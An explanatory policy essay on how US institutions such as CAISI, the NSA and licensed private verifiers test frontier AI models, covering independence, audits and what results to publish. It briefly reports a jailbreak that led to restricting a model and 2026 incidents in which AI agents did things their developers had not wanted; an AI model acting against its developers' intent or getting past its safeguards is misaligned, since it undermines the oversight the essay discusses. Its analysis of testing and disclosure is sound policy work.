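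Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre was also only peripherally involved in the government's biggest decisions that month, which were to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and to delay GPT-5.6. Sexton writes that the order against Fable came after another company found a jailbreak and told officials who had taken no part in earlier safety testing. If that is right, a larger testing budget alone wouldn't have changed how the government made that decision.

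Fall resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that a Commerce Department official indicated the appointment had been interim from the start. But in a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cited press reports that the White House had forced out both men. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head of the centre, and it still had no permanent director in November.

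Despite the reported pause, two model assessments appeared that summer. CAISI (2026) released its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 17 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint report on Kimi K3 on 23 July and updated it in August. In late November, the news section of NIST's CAISI page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment.

NIST also kept publishing guidance, with draft advice on evaluation in August and on uplift studies in November, and the centre issued practices for handling AI incidents in October. Reports on individual models seem to have stopped after the summer, but the Associated Press's statement that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad.

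Both summer reports were about Chinese models. If the centre describes the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail and keeps its findings on American ones private, buyers may wrongly conclude that American models have fewer problems.

Members of Congress from both parties asked about the changes. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House on 26 June asking it to let the centre publish its research where possible. In August, Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators questioned the administration's standards for judging a model's risk to national security (Office of Senator Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Khanna asked why the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The main findings the centre listed for GLM-5.2 include nothing on the subject, even though Trump's AI Action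 Plan called for such research and for publishing it "as appropriate".

In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre. Some people think closer ties could bring the centre more attention and money, while critics worry that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry.

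The centre had little part in the June decisions, and more influence would help it. But an informal arrangement is a bad way to gain influence, because outsiders can't tell who asked for a change to a report. The centre could guard against this by recording every change requested by officials outside the centre and showing that record to Congress.

### The bill to make the centre permanent

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that on 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law. Representative Jay Obernolte's bill would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Authorisation only permits the spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

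Obernolte himself called $20 million "insufficient". He proposed raising the amount to $100 million and removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both amendments because he thought it was too early to know the right numbers. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favoured more money but didn't want the issue to endanger the bill.

The bill had probably not become law by late November, since the centre was still using a different name. Like the other AI bills, it will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

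If it passes, a law can give the centre fixed duties and make it harder to abolish, but it can't guarantee independence. If the White House can dismiss the director after four days, staff may still hesitate to publish a result the White House dislikes. A fixed term for the director and a duty to send results to Congress would do more to protect staff.

### Separating the standard from the verdict

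The NSA both sets the classified threshold and judges models against it, so the Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres to assess the agency's tests. These centres are private or university-run organisations that work mainly for the government, such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money. This would resemble FedRAMP, the government's system for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors check a product and officials make the final decision.

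This would make the assessors independent of developers, but not as independent of the government, because the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would choose them. The federation counts the centres' existing relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships would speed up the work, but a laboratory that relies on defence contracts may be reluctant to report that the NSA's test is poor.

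A sponsor outside the defence department would reduce this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new research centre under the Commerce Department, which could assess the NSA's tests from the outside. But the centre would also promote American AI products abroad, and it would be better to give that job to another organisation.

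### A security agency or a civilian body

The case for having a security agency run the tests is strongest for hacking. The NSA knows which techniques foreign attackers use and has secure places to test them. But it works in secret by default and has little reason to study harms outside its field. It also spies on foreign networks, so it may see a model's hacking ability as an opportunity as well as a danger.

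Other agencies could balance the NSA. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that CISA and the Treasury share responsibility for setting up the classified tests. But CISA, the obvious candidate, is weak. It has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, and the White House has proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million.

A civilian standards body can publish its methods, work with universities and foreign institutes, and test for biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking. Budd (2026) argues that NIST's experts have become a trusted resource for leading developers. Companies may share more with testers who can't punish them, so it is better not to give testers power over releases. Sexton adds that with this power, their reviews could take far longer than the few months between new models.

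Britain combines the two kinds of expertise, as when AISI worked with the National Cyber Security Centre on Zero Energy. The United States could do something similar by having CAISSI run and publish the unclassified tests and the NSA supply the classified ones. Budd also wants the two agencies to work together. CAISSI would need more staff with security clearances, because it can't design realistic tests without knowing what the NSA has learned about attackers.

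### Private verifiers and auditors

The FRONTIER Act would give much of the checking to government-licensed private companies. Supporters argue that these companies would keep pace with the industry and that a president would find it harder to interfere with them. Sexton replies that under the current bill the Commerce Secretary would still decide whether to restrict a model, so political pressure could affect the outcome. The bill would not require anyone to decide before a launch whether the model was safe to release.

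The larger problem is that developers would pay the verifiers. Suppose each verifier catches a dangerous model 90 percent of the time. If a developer can quietly consult three of them and submit only the most favourable report, the regulator learns of the danger only when all three catch it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of that is

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

So three good verifiers would protect the public less than one would. The government could prevent this by assigning a verifier to each developer, paying the verifier from an industry fee and requiring every report to go to the regulator.

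The White House accord that six companies signed in September requires less of auditors. The companies committed to "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, an outside firm's audits and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports that the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended.

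That standard suits the incidents of 2026, in which agents did things their developers hadn't wanted. It works less well for judging misuse. If a developer deliberately lets its model answer most dual-use chemistry questions, the model is working as intended even when the person asking is a poisoner. To assess misuse, an auditor would need a standard written by someone other than the developer.

The government may also check the companies' claims itself. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested in October that auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Officials need their own testers to verify compliance, so private auditing doesn't remove the need for a public institute. Private auditors could save the institute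 work by covering routine matters such as security procedures and record-keeping.

### What to publish and what to keep secret

Publishing results lets people outside government find mistakes. CAISI published all nine scores behind its eight-month estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without them, critics could not have shown how much the estimate depended on three of the tests. If the estimate had stayed in a classified briefing, ministers might have taken it as fact.

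Companies also use the results to choose products. Budd argues that CAISI's findings on DeepSeek help businesses avoid unsafe models. Publishing the results protects the institute's independence too, because officials have a harder time suppressing a finding when people expect a report.

Publishing the reports is risky because attackers read them too. Criminals can use a ranking of models by hacking ability to choose a model, and they may learn how to repeat a successful attack from a record of it. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than comparable American models. That general finding is of little help to attackers, since anyone can download the model and try it. A list of the questions it answered would be much more useful to them.

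The Kimi K3 report shows that testers can publish detailed results without giving attackers instructions. It gives the number of tasks the model completed, the margin of error, how far the model got through the simulated network and the name of the public benchmark used, but leaves out the attack code the models wrote. It also came out four days before Moonshot's promised deadline for releasing the weights, which gave defenders a little warning.

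Secrecy is easier to justify for unreleased closed models. If testers find a way past a model's safeguards, they should give the developer time to fix it before they describe it publicly. They could still publish the model's scores on the day it launches.

An institute should decide what it will publish before it tests a model. If it publishes nine reassuring reports and says nothing about the tenth model, people will guess that the tenth result was alarming. The institute could avoid this by publishing the same basic facts about every model: which version it tested, what access it had, which dangers it tested for, and the scores with their margins of error. It could send sensitive details to cleared members of Congress, who would notice if the White House tried to suppress a warning.
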